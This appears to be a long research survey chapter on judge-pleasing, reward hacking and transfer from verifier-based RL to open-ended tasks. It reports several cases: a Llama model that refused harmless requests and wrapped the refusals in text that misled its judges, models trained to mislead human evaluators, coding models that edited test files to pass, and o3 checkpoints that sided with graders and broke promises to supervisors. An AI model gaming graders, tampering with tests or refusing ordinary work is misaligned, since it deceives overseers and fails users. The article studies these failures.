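An output is judge-pleasing if its score with a particular judge rises while its quality does not. The comparison is with another output for the same prompt, which in a study of transfer comes from the control copy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score S into three parts:

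S = Q + B + ε

As before, Q is quality. B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random error. The judge-pleasing part of a gain is the change in B. If training raises the average score by 10 points and quality accounts for 4 of them, the other 6 are judge-pleasing, apart from any random error. Researchers can rarely do this subtraction, because it requires quality and scores to be on the same scale. In the simplest case, the score rises but the outputs are no better, and researchers only need to rank the outputs by quality to show this.

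Some papers define the related term "reward hacking" more strictly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from an imperfect reward that correlates with the true reward on the base model's behavior. Under its definition, as restated in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), hacking occurs if training on the imperfect reward lowers the model's true reward below its starting level. Pleasing the judge without being better also includes cases where quality stays the same.

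A correlation between the judge's scores and true quality does little to prevent reward hacking once training changes the outputs. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking even when the imperfect reward had a significant positive correlation with the true one.

Random judge error averages out over many prompts and repeated judgments, but a gain from pleasing the judge remains. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looked for lasting errors by having two judges grade a model every 20 training steps. Scores from the judge that supplied the rewards rose steadily, while scores from a stronger judge in another model family rose and then fell. The paper attributes the fall to reward hacking, since a constant bias in the stronger judge would shift all its scores equally. But the fall could also come from the stronger judge's bias against a style that becomes more common during training,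 such as the bias against padding in newer judges.

If persuasive wrong answers earn rewards, training makes them more common, whether or not the model has any representation of a judge. Deliberate deception, by contrast, requires the model to represent what the judge will believe and exploit that.

Making a text clearer improves it if the added clarity helps its intended readers. Loan advice, for example, is better if a shopkeeper can find the main risk in ten seconds than if they have to read the page twice.

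### Three hard cases

Adding headings to an argument may make it easier to follow without changing its content. Suppose the headings are worth 2 points to the reader, but the judge raises the score by 8. Then 2 of those points reflect a real improvement, and the other 6 come from pleasing the judge. The definition applies to changes in score because a single verdict on the whole output would miss this split.

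Lengthening an answer with one more true point improves it if the reader needed the point, and makes it worse if the point buries something more important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical questions, with rewards from a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They then had three leading models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. When given the criteria, these models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the criteria they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

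On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and under 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The judge could therefore apply the criteria properly and still reward a worse answer. The preference for the original also came from language models, which may penalize length too heavily, but the longer answers did contain more incorrect claims.

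**A more confident tone.** Confidence helps a reader if it matches how often the model is right. If a model is right 70% of the time both before and after training but now sounds certain of everything, readers can no longer use its tone to decide which answers to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured a related effect with human judges, who had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Training on human preferences made the model better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. The tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could establish that quality had not improved.

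### Similar judges, very different models

The most detailed experiment on training against judges comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They needed a fixed standard of quality for open-ended prompts, so they appointed one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b served as the "gold-standard" judge, and its scores from 0 to 9 counted as correct by definition. The experiment had three stages:

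1. The gold-standard judge scored responses to a wide range of prompts, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
2. The researchers used these to train smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, after learning to imitate the gold-standard judge's own reasoning.
3. Each small judge supplied the rewards for training other models on about 117,000 new prompts. Both the small judge and the gold-standard judge then scored the trained models on 1,000 prompts held out from training.

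Before the third stage, Liu and colleagues measured how well the small judges agreed with the gold-standard judge on 738 responses. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The results gave little warning of what happened in training:

| Judge that supplied the rewards | Agreement with the gold standard | Did the trained models end with high gold-standard scores? |
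|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria for each prompt | 89.72 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.99 | No |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.94 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.34 | Yes |

Almost every trained model eventually got close to the maximum score from its own judge. With the judges that didn't reason, the gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

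Two of the judges in the table had nearly identical agreement (85.99 and 85.94) and opposite results. The agreement test used existing responses from other models, so it couldn't show how a judge would treat the unusual responses that a model finds by training against that judge. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) similarly reports that finer rating scales often improved training without consistently making judgments more accurate.

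The models that succeeded by the gold standard improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from one of them, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge. It had stopped doing the tasks and instead refused harmless requests, surrounding the refusals with text that misled the judge about what a good response would be.

They then entered this model in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It scored 89.6%, level with DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o4-mini (79.8%). Among the established models, only o3 scored higher, at 92.4%. These scores include style control, a correction for length and layout, which raised the Llama model's score from 85.6% even though the model wasn't writing the stories.

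Its score on the benchmark's hard technical prompts, 39.1%, was less remarkable. But another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, used similar tricks to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%.

### Why a stronger judge did not help

In this experiment, evaluating with a better judge than the one used in training did not expose the useless responses. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 were much larger or more capable than the 4B judge that had supplied the rewards, yet both gave those responses high scores. GPT-4.1 did so even with different instructions and prompts. The gold-standard judge's instructions already included a warning about responses written to manipulate the score, and more specific warnings made no difference. The researchers found the problem by reading the responses.

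The safeguard was weaker here because the small judge had learned its reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, so the two probably shared weaknesses, and because OpenAI made both of the stronger judges. The strategy was less effective for models that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, which did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard.

Stronger judges did expose hacking in other experiments. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, its scores kept rising while the scores from the three leading models leveled off. Among the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met, the share that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training.

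A stronger judge can reveal a false gain, but its approval doesn't show that the gain is real. Training against a judge doesn't always produce bad outputs, however. *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes a method in which a judge compares pairs of outputs while the criteria gradually change. Human readers preferred the resulting model's stories 70% of the time.

### The argument from never having seen a judge

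Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards seems to avoid all this. A defender of judged results could argue as follows:

1. A program that checked mathematical answers supplied all the model's rewards.
2. Pleasing a judge could not have earned the model anything, so it had no incentive to learn how.
3. The higher scores it now gets from a judge must therefore reflect better outputs.

The argument has some force, because the Llama model needed hundreds of steps of rewards from a judge to find its strategy, and a model that practises only mathematics is very unlikely to find the same strategy by accident. But the conclusion holds only if the training also leaves every feature that the judge overrates unchanged, and this can fail in at least four ways.

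**An incidental shift in style.** A feature can become more common because it tends to accompany right answers, even though the verifier ignores it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a feature that can be read off the output, it reduces to

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where T is the average level of the feature, s is its level in one output, and ω is the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are in numbered steps. If these are right more often, an update might multiply their probability by 1.14 and that of the other answers by 0.94. The share in numbered steps then rises to 0.30 × 1.14 = 34.2%, and the covariance is the difference, 0.042. Many such updates can change a model's style considerably. If the habit carries over to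 essays and the judge likes numbered steps, the essay scores rise too.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each shown with a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were correct, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When 10% or 25% were correct, it ignored them. This shows that a reward for correctness can teach a model to defer to the user, which some judges might like. But copying the suggestion often earned the reward, so the habit wasn't purely accidental.

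In their second experiment, which is closer to ordinary training, they trained another model on mathematical word problems and tracked 15 of its internal features. Features that initially correlated with right answers generally grew stronger, and those that correlated with wrong answers generally weakened. The researchers didn't identify what the features represented, so the experiment can't show whether a judge would have noticed the changes.

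An incidental shift isn't aimed at the judge, so it can lower a score as easily as raise it, but the error can still be large.

The first premise is often false for released models because a reward model was used elsewhere in their training. DeepSeek-R1, for example, made its largest gains in win rate in the stage that introduced reward models. A single reward can also combine signals from a verifier and a judge. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests a reward that adds a bonus to the verifier's score when a judge also rates the response highly.

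A controlled study may start both copies from a chat model that has already learned from a reward model to give pleasing answers. Training one copy on mathematics could then strengthen that tendency. Starting both from a base model without any preference training removes most of this risk.

**Preferences that the reward model and the judge share.** Using different systems as the reward model and the evaluation judge helps only if they overrate different things. In the experiment with the bonus, the judge in training used the same quality instructions as the evaluation. The resulting models generally scored higher on response quality than models trained with the paper's method, which used no judge. But on one of the two models tested, the paper's method did better on 10 of the 11 measures.

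Two judges' mistakes can also overlap without shared instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues classified more than 53,000 cases in which one of two training judges wrongly gave credit, for example by accepting an answer that met only half of a criterion. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but each type made up almost the same share of both judges' mistakes. A model that learns to exploit one judge's mistakes may therefore also benefit from another's, much as a student model can benefit from [preference leakage](#) when the judge is related to its teacher.

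**Choosing checkpoints by their judged scores.** Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and have to decide which to keep. Suppose ten checkpoints write equally good essays, and random error gives each one's score a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts would remove this bias, but not any advantage it got from writing in a style the judge scores highly, because the same judge would reward that style again.

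In the runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its scores were a misleading guide to when to stop training. They were highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run, although the panel's scores had peaked in the middle. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical conversations, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A developer can also use a judge to choose among models trained only with a verifier. Choosing the best of ten models selects much less strongly for what the judge likes than thousands of training updates do, so it can favor an existing style but is unlikely to produce anything as strange as the Llama model's refusals.

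A careful experiment can rule out most of these routes by starting from a base model, using only a verifier and fixing the final step in advance. The incidental shift in style remains, and only [further tests](#) can separate it from better reasoning. Outsiders usually can't rule out any of the four for a released commercial model.

### Learning to side with the grader

A model trained only with a verifier has not been trained on a judge's scores, but the verifier is still a grader. The model could learn to look for whatever its grader rewards and later do the same with a judge. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research call this behavior reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), and they count a judge in an evaluation as one kind of grader. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for a random odd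 number but included stray text indicating that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

A model that wants to help its user and one that wants a high grade usually behave alike, so the researchers set the two aims against each other. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes how they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders favored one coding style and users favored another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If f is the first style, G the grader and D the other party, the measure is

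grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D doesn't − rate of f when D prefers f and G doesn't

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training, while gaps between other pairs of parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

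What a model learns about its graders can also affect its honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that they reward honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

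The result most relevant to verifiers comes from two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, with unit tests as the only source of reward. Both models learned to cheat by editing the test files. They also became more responsive to a supposed grader's taste in coding style, although the tests never scored style. For a choice between two styles, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses motives centered on scoring well.

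This weakens the claim that verifier training gives a model no reason to please a judge, but it is only indirect evidence about judged essays. All the tasks involved code, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. The models also got the grader's preferences from the study's documents, whereas in a chat evaluation a model would have to recognize the test and guess the judge's preferences from an ordinary request. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run, and the two models that learned to cheat had a verifier that was easy to cheat.

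The early o3 checkpoint was also much less sensitive to the grader than the late one. So when a small base model has had a few hundred updates on mathematics, false gains are more likely to come from an incidental change in style than from an attempt to please the judge.

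## Controlled training studies of transfer to open-ended tasks

Yin and colleagues, whose chat scores illustrated the problem of scale earlier, ran the fullest controlled experiment on transfer to open-ended tasks. They trained copies of the 4-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-4B-Base and varied the prompts and the reward separately.

### Crossing prompts with rewards

Each copy practised on 5,000 prompts from one of three pools, going through them 15 times with the same training algorithm:

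- competition problems in mathematics, with reference answers
- questions from the web, also with reference answers, mostly in science and engineering but with some business, economics and history
- chat prompts without reference answers, such as a teacher's request for help with a science project

Either a verifier or a reward model provided the reward, but chat prompts always used the reward model. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the answers on the two chat tests. All scores in the table are percentages.

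| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 45.5 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

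On Arena-Hard, training on mathematics with a verifier produced 71% of the gain from training directly on chat, compared with the 45% calculated earlier for AlpacaEval.

Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval when the training prompts were open-ended web questions and 4.4 when they were mathematics problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that responses to a competition problem differ little beyond the final answer, so a reward model has less basis for preferring one over another.

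There are three possible explanations for the 25.6-point gain from mathematics with a verifier, and they make different predictions:

- If the model learned to reason better about whatever it is asked, other judges should notice the gain too, and a model that already chats well should also benefit.
- If its style merely drifted towards the judge's taste, the gain should shrink with a different judge or a correction for style.
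- If the training elicited an existing ability to write complete answers, the gain should come early, level off, and be small in models that already write complete answers.

### Two checks that leave out the base model

The second judge mentioned earlier, which gave lower win rates, was Gemini 3.8 Flash. It graded three of the trained models. On AlpacaEval, the copy trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 8.9%, the copy trained on web questions with a verifier scored 11.4%, and the copy trained on chat scored 21.9%. On Arena-Hard, they scored 32.8%, 32.9% and 40.5%, respectively.

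Gemini did not grade the base model in either the main comparison or the appendix. Its scores therefore support the claim that chat training beats mathematics training, but they don't show transfer, which here means that mathematics training beats the base model.

The missing score also limits what we can say about the size of the transfer. If Gemini would have given the base model a win rate of b, the share of the direct gain achieved by mathematics training is

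share = (8.9 − b) / (21.9 − b)

This is 41% if b is 0, 35% if b is 2, and 26% if b is 4.3, the score from the first judge. The 45% figure is therefore impossible under the second judge, whatever the base model would have scored.

Arena-Hard's style correction, which adjusts for length and markdown, slightly lowered both scores, to 62.8% for the copy trained on mathematics and 77.0% for the chat copy. The base model has no corrected score because its saved responses lacked data that the correction requires.

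### How much of the gain is better formatting?

The base model's win rate of 4.3% partly reflects answers that were cut off. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of its answers hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training.

If every answer that hit the limit lost its comparison, the base model's other answers must have won about 26.5 / 0.744 = 35.6% of theirs. If training had changed nothing except to reduce the share of answers hitting the limit to 3.2%, the Arena-Hard score would have risen to about 34.5%, a gain of 8 points compared with the actual 37.7. This rough estimate leaves out other formatting faults, such as a complete answer followed by an invented question.

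The timing of the gain also points to formatting. These are the scores of the copy trained on mathematics with a verifier, where HumanEval is a test of short programming tasks:

| Passes through the prompts | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 75.6 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 78.4 | 81.1 | 27.2 |
| 10 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 29.7 |
| 15 | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |

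After one pass, the model had made about half of its eventual gain in mathematics, but its chat score had not improved. The chat score then rose sharply at the same time as the programming score, which had collapsed to 7.3%. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each copy learned the response format. The chat score hardly improved after the fifth pass.

General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained from the same base model on 46 times as many questions, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. More training on questions with checkable answers apparently had little effect once the model had reached this level.

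Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on 5,000 ordinary conversations, which should have taught it what a chat answer looks like, but it scored only 2.6% on AlpacaEval. This counts against a pure formatting explanation. However, the training also cut the model's MATH500 score to 46.2%, so it may have harmed the model in ways that hid any benefit.

The other result comes from an analysis of errors on MATH500. After mathematics training with a verifier, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% of problems, while correct solutions with badly formatted answers fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%. But the researchers counted endless repetition and unfinished responses as reasoning errors, so some of the drop could come from the model learning to finish its responses.

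Longer answers can't explain the chat gain. The median AlpacaEval answer shrank from 668 tokens to about 440 after training with a verifier.

### Starting from a model that can already chat

Comparing starting models helps separate elicitation from better reasoning. Yin and colleagues repeated the training on a larger base model and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. They also gave their own chat-trained copy a second round of training on mathematics with a verifier. *DeepSeek-R1* adds results from the first round of reinforcement learning on a much larger model, which had already been trained to imitate conversational examples. The table gives changes in percentage points after training with verifiers.

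| Starting model | Already trained to chat? | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | No | +8.2 | +25.6 | +37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | No | +14.0 | +21.4 | +23.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Yes | +3.2 | +2.5 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base after chat training | Yes | +1.2 | −9.0 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Dev1 | Yes | +1.7 | +5.7 | −3.8 |

The large gains appear only in models that had not yet learned to chat. We would expect this if the training elicits abilities the models already had, but it is hard to reconcile with a general improvement in reasoning that makes every model a better adviser.

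The comparison has weaknesses because the models and judges differ. The two smaller chat-trained models also improved little in mathematics, so they may have learned too little to transfer. DeepSeek's model is more informative because it gained 15 points on AIME in the same stage.

Yin and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics first and then on chat. If the mathematics training had helped with conversation, this model should have outperformed the copy trained only on chat. It scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard (80.3% against 79.4%) but much lower on AlpacaEval (48.8% against 61.2%).

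### Flat GPQA scores and rising chat scores

After mathematics training with a verifier, the GPQA Diamond score stayed at 43.4%, while the AlpacaEval win rate rose sevenfold. Better general reasoning should have raised both. A change in style or formatting could raise the AlpacaEval win rate alone, so these results look like evidence against real transfer.

But GPQA is too imprecise to support this argument, as its standard error suggests. The copy trained on web questions with a verifier scored 53.5% after five passes and 38.9% after fifteen. When Yin and colleagues trained two copies on the same mixture with different random seeds, the copies scored 45.0% and 49.0%. This noise could easily have hidden a real gain of several points.

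The split went the other way in the DeepSeek stage just described, where GPQA rose from 66.1% to 70.7% while Arena-Hard fell. Neither score can therefore substitute for the other. DeepSeek's training data included science questions, so the GPQA gain may come partly from direct training.

### A reward model with the judge's taste

The copy trained on chat is the reference point for direct training, but its 61.2% may be inflated if its reward model and the judge overrate the same features.

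Yin and colleagues tried two smaller reward models, and the resulting copies scored 54.0% and 53.5% on AlpacaEval, still far above the copies trained with verifiers. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular reward model, but shared preferences could still explain it, because all three reward models were trained on the same preference data.

Scores from the second judge, Gemini, are a better test. With Gemini as judge, the chat copy's lead over the mathematics copy fell from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. The chat copy still won, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on the first judge's preferences, though Gemini could share them.

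If part of the chat copy's gain comes from matching the judge's biases rather than giving better answers, the real gain from direct training is smaller than measured, and mathematics training achieves more than 45% of it. A biased judge can therefore cause transfer to be underestimated as well as overestimated.

The chat training improved more than style. It raised the MATH500 score to 79.2%, almost as high as mathematics training did, although only 4.4% of its prompts involved mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may recognize correct reasoning. But random rewards had also raised the mathematics scores of some Qwen models, so the chat training may have elicited an ability that the base model already had. The experiment didn't include a copy trained with random rewards, which would have helped decide between these explanations.

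### Passing one model's thinking to another

A model's final answer mixes the quality of its thinking with its skill in writing. Li, Pang and Yu (2026), in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, tried to separate the two with a method called cross-generation:

1. One model receives a question and writes its thinking.
2. The researchers give the question and this thinking to another model.
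3. The other model writes only the final answer.
4. A grader scores the answer.

If the thinking is good, it should improve the answers of any model that receives it. The researchers applied the method to three sizes of Qwen3, using an answer key for difficult mathematics problems and Llama-3-70B as the judge for AlpacaEval. These are the results for the smallest and largest models, in percent:

| Source of the thinking | Source of the answer | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
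|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.7B | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| 8B | 1.7B | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| 1.7B | 8B | 66.0 | 61.2 |
| 8B | 8B | 83.5 | 67.7 |

In mathematics, the small model did almost as well as the large one when given the large model's thinking. On chat prompts, the large model's thinking raised the small model's win rate by 10.6 points, while switching to the large model for the answer raised it by 15.2. Li and colleagues concluded that thinking helps much less with general questions than with mathematics, and that developers still need to train models on general questions directly.

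The contrast is partly due to the tasks themselves. When a model finishes thinking about a mathematics problem, it has usually written down the solution, so the second model only has to copy it. For a chat answer, the second model still has to compose the response, with facts and wording that the thinking may not contain. The gain of 10.6 points from the thinking alone is also considerable.

More importantly, this experiment compares released models of different sizes, not one model before and after RLVR, so it doesn't test the claim in the paper's title. No experiment in the paper trains a model on mathematics and then passes the trained model's thinking to another model that answers general questions.

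### The shortcut hypothesis

Li and colleagues compared models before and after training on general questions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on ExpertQA, a collection of specialist questions, with rewards from the reward model ArmoRM. They then combined thinking from either the original or the trained model with answers from either one. A separate run on mathematics used a verifier.

| Thinking | Answer | ExpertQA reward | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
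|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Before | 0.1842 | 55.00 |
| After | Before | 0.1849 | 62.60 |
| Before | After | 0.2148 | 62.45 |
| After | After | 0.2182 | 64.20 |

On ExpertQA, the trained model's thinking barely improved the original model's answers, while the trained model wrote higher-scoring answers even when it started from the original model's thinking. The researchers attribute this to a shortcut available on general questions, where a model can earn a higher score by changing how it writes the answer, without thinking any better. A correct mathematical answer, by contrast, depends on sound reasoning.

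They also measured how strongly thinking determines the result. They sampled eight pieces of thinking per question and eight answers from each, and defined a coupling ratio

ρ = σ_thinking / σ_answer

where σ_thinking is the standard deviation of the average scores for different pieces of thinking, and σ_answer is the typical standard deviation among answers that follow the same thinking. For Qwen3-1.7B on ExpertQA, ρ was most often around 0.65, so scores varied more between answers with the same thinking than between different pieces of thinking. The true influence of thinking is probably weaker still. Averages of eight answers vary by chance, and this alone would give a ratio of about 1/√8 = 0.35 even if the thinking had no effect.

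The mathematics results fit the hypothesis less well than the paper suggests. New thinking raised accuracy by 7.60 points, but new answers from old thinking raised it by 7.45. The thinking was limited to about 2,000 tokens, so the model may have finished some of its reasoning in the answer.

Another weakness is that ArmoRM supplied both the rewards during training and the scores afterwards, and the paper names no separate judge for its win rates in these experiments. After training, the model's answers beat the base version's on every ExpertQA test question. A consistent change in style that ArmoRM scores highly could easily produce this 100% win rate, whereas it would be surprising if a few hours of training had improved the substance of a small model's answers to every specialist question.

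Li and colleagues developed a method called START to block the shortcut. The first stage computes training updates from only the thinking tokens, and the second trains the thinking and answers together. The final model beat one with ordinary training in 59.2% of comparisons. Its thinking also mentioned the user's likely needs in 90.5% of cases, compared with 54.8% for ordinary training.

However, the first stage also changed how the model writes answers. When the researchers combined old thinking with answers from the newly trained model, the reward rose by 0.0055, slightly more than the 0.0046 from new thinking with old answers. The same weights produce both the thinking and the answers, so training one can change the other. Mathematics practice could likewise affect a model's essays without improving its reasoning about the topic.

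### What thinking adds when the reward is direct

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found evidence that reasoning is useful in chat, despite its weak transfer there. They trained pairs of models on about 7,500 real chat prompts with the same reward model. One model in each pair wrote out its thinking before answering, and the other answered immediately. Most pairs first learned from example responses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the thinking removed for the model that answered immediately.

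They repeated this for six starting points based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With GPT-4o as the judge, the thinking model's AlpacaEval win rate was 3.0 to 13.1 points higher than its counterpart's. Because the same reward model trained both, any preference it shares with GPT-4o can't by itself explain the difference. Thinking could still help a model identify which responses the reward model scores highly.

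Some checkable results suggest that this happened, or at least that the reward model failed to detect important errors. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with thinking raised its average on three chat benchmarks from 10.1 to 44.0, but its score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 75.6% to 57.1%. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether an answer obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas". A user who had given that instruction would probably consider the new answers worse.

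These results also qualify the finding that reinforcement learning on general questions barely improves thinking. For the two models that started as base models and learned from examples, the advantage of thinking on the chat benchmarks shrank during reinforcement learning, from 4.4 to 3.3 points for Llama and from 6.8 to 3.7 for Qwen. For the two that started from instruction-tuned models, it grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points for Llama and from 4.0 to 7.4 for Qwen.

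The choice of reward model may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced their reward model with ArmoRM, the average chat score of their thinking Llama model fell from 35.4 to 14.8. A weak reward model could therefore be part of the reason Li and colleagues did not observe better thinking.

### Some transfer or little transfer

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that skills learned from checkable tasks "do not naturally transfer" to everyday ones, but their tables can support the opposite conclusion. They tested SimpleRL-Zoo, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. One of the tests, WildBench, compares answers with a reference and gives scores from −100 to 100.

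| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | WildBench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.5 | −65.8 | 39.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 35.4 | 4.9 | 53.2 |
| Developer's instruction-tuned model | 37.1 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on chat, with thinking | 54.0 | 22.2 | 54.0 |

The version trained on mathematics did far better than the base model. It was slightly worse than the developer's instruction-tuned model on AlpacaEval and much worse on WildBench, but somewhat better at creative writing. It was far behind the version trained on chat on AlpacaEval, but almost level with it at creative writing. People who disagree about how much transfers may therefore accept the same results and differ only in which baseline they use.

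The base model is the right baseline for determining whether mathematics training caused the chat scores to change, and against that baseline it did. A developer whose model can already chat needs to know what additional mathematics training would do, and for such models the measured gains are small or negative. Huan and colleagues use a third standard, the Transferability Index, which divides by the gain in mathematics.

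Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and short training runs. Yin and colleagues ran 60 rounds of updates with 1,024 responses each, or about 61,000 responses. R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental model, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million. The small models also wrote at most 3,072 tokens per response during training and didn't use a separate thinking mode. A larger model trained for longer might learn habits of checking and planning that the small models had no chance to develop.

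R1-Zero provides little evidence of transfer, since its win rate on AlpacaEval was only 24.7% after its reasoning training. But it also mixed languages and wrote answers that were hard to read, which could have lowered its score even if its reasoning had improved. DeepSeek did not publish a chat score for the base model, so the size of any transfer is unknown.

The choice of training tasks may matter as much as the size of the model. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles that give a short program and its output and ask for several inputs that would produce that output. On new puzzles of similar difficulty, the model worked backwards through the program in 85% of cases. On three harder sets it did so in fewer than half, and often tried inputs one after another until it ran out of tokens. Accuracy on the hardest set was 6%. Adding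 puzzles with only one solution to the training mix nearly doubled how often the model worked backwards, even though those puzzles were less similar to the test. Since a reasoning method can fail to carry over to harder versions of the same puzzle, we can't assume it will carry over to writing a business plan. However, a different mixture of checkable tasks might carry over better than mathematics alone.

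The chat benchmarks also include many requests that need little reasoning, so a model could get better at difficult advice or research planning without much change in its average score. Language models or reward models graded all the open-ended answers in these three studies, so nobody knows whether human experts would have seen the same gains.

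## Expert grading and answers that are withheld or arrive later

Researchers can measure open-ended work without an LLM judge by asking experts to grade it, or by setting a task that is open-ended for the model but has an answer the grader already holds or will receive later.

### Automatic and expert scores for the same code

Software is a useful place to start because the same piece of work can get both kinds of score. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, attempted 18 real requests for fixes and features from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each one, and 1.3 hours on average. METR scored the agent's code in two ways:

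- A program ran the tests that the human author of the original change had written, which the agent had not seen. The agent passed all of them 38% of the time, with a 95% margin of 19 points either way.
- METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and asked whether the project could accept each one without substantial extra work. None was good enough.

The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem, and every change had at least three of them.

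| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as brittle or unreadable code | 64% | 50% |

Changes that passed the tests had the last four problems about as often as changes that failed. This matters for transfer because documentation and readable code are the more open-ended parts of the job. A model could get better at making code work without improving at the rest, and a test suite would not detect that lack of improvement.

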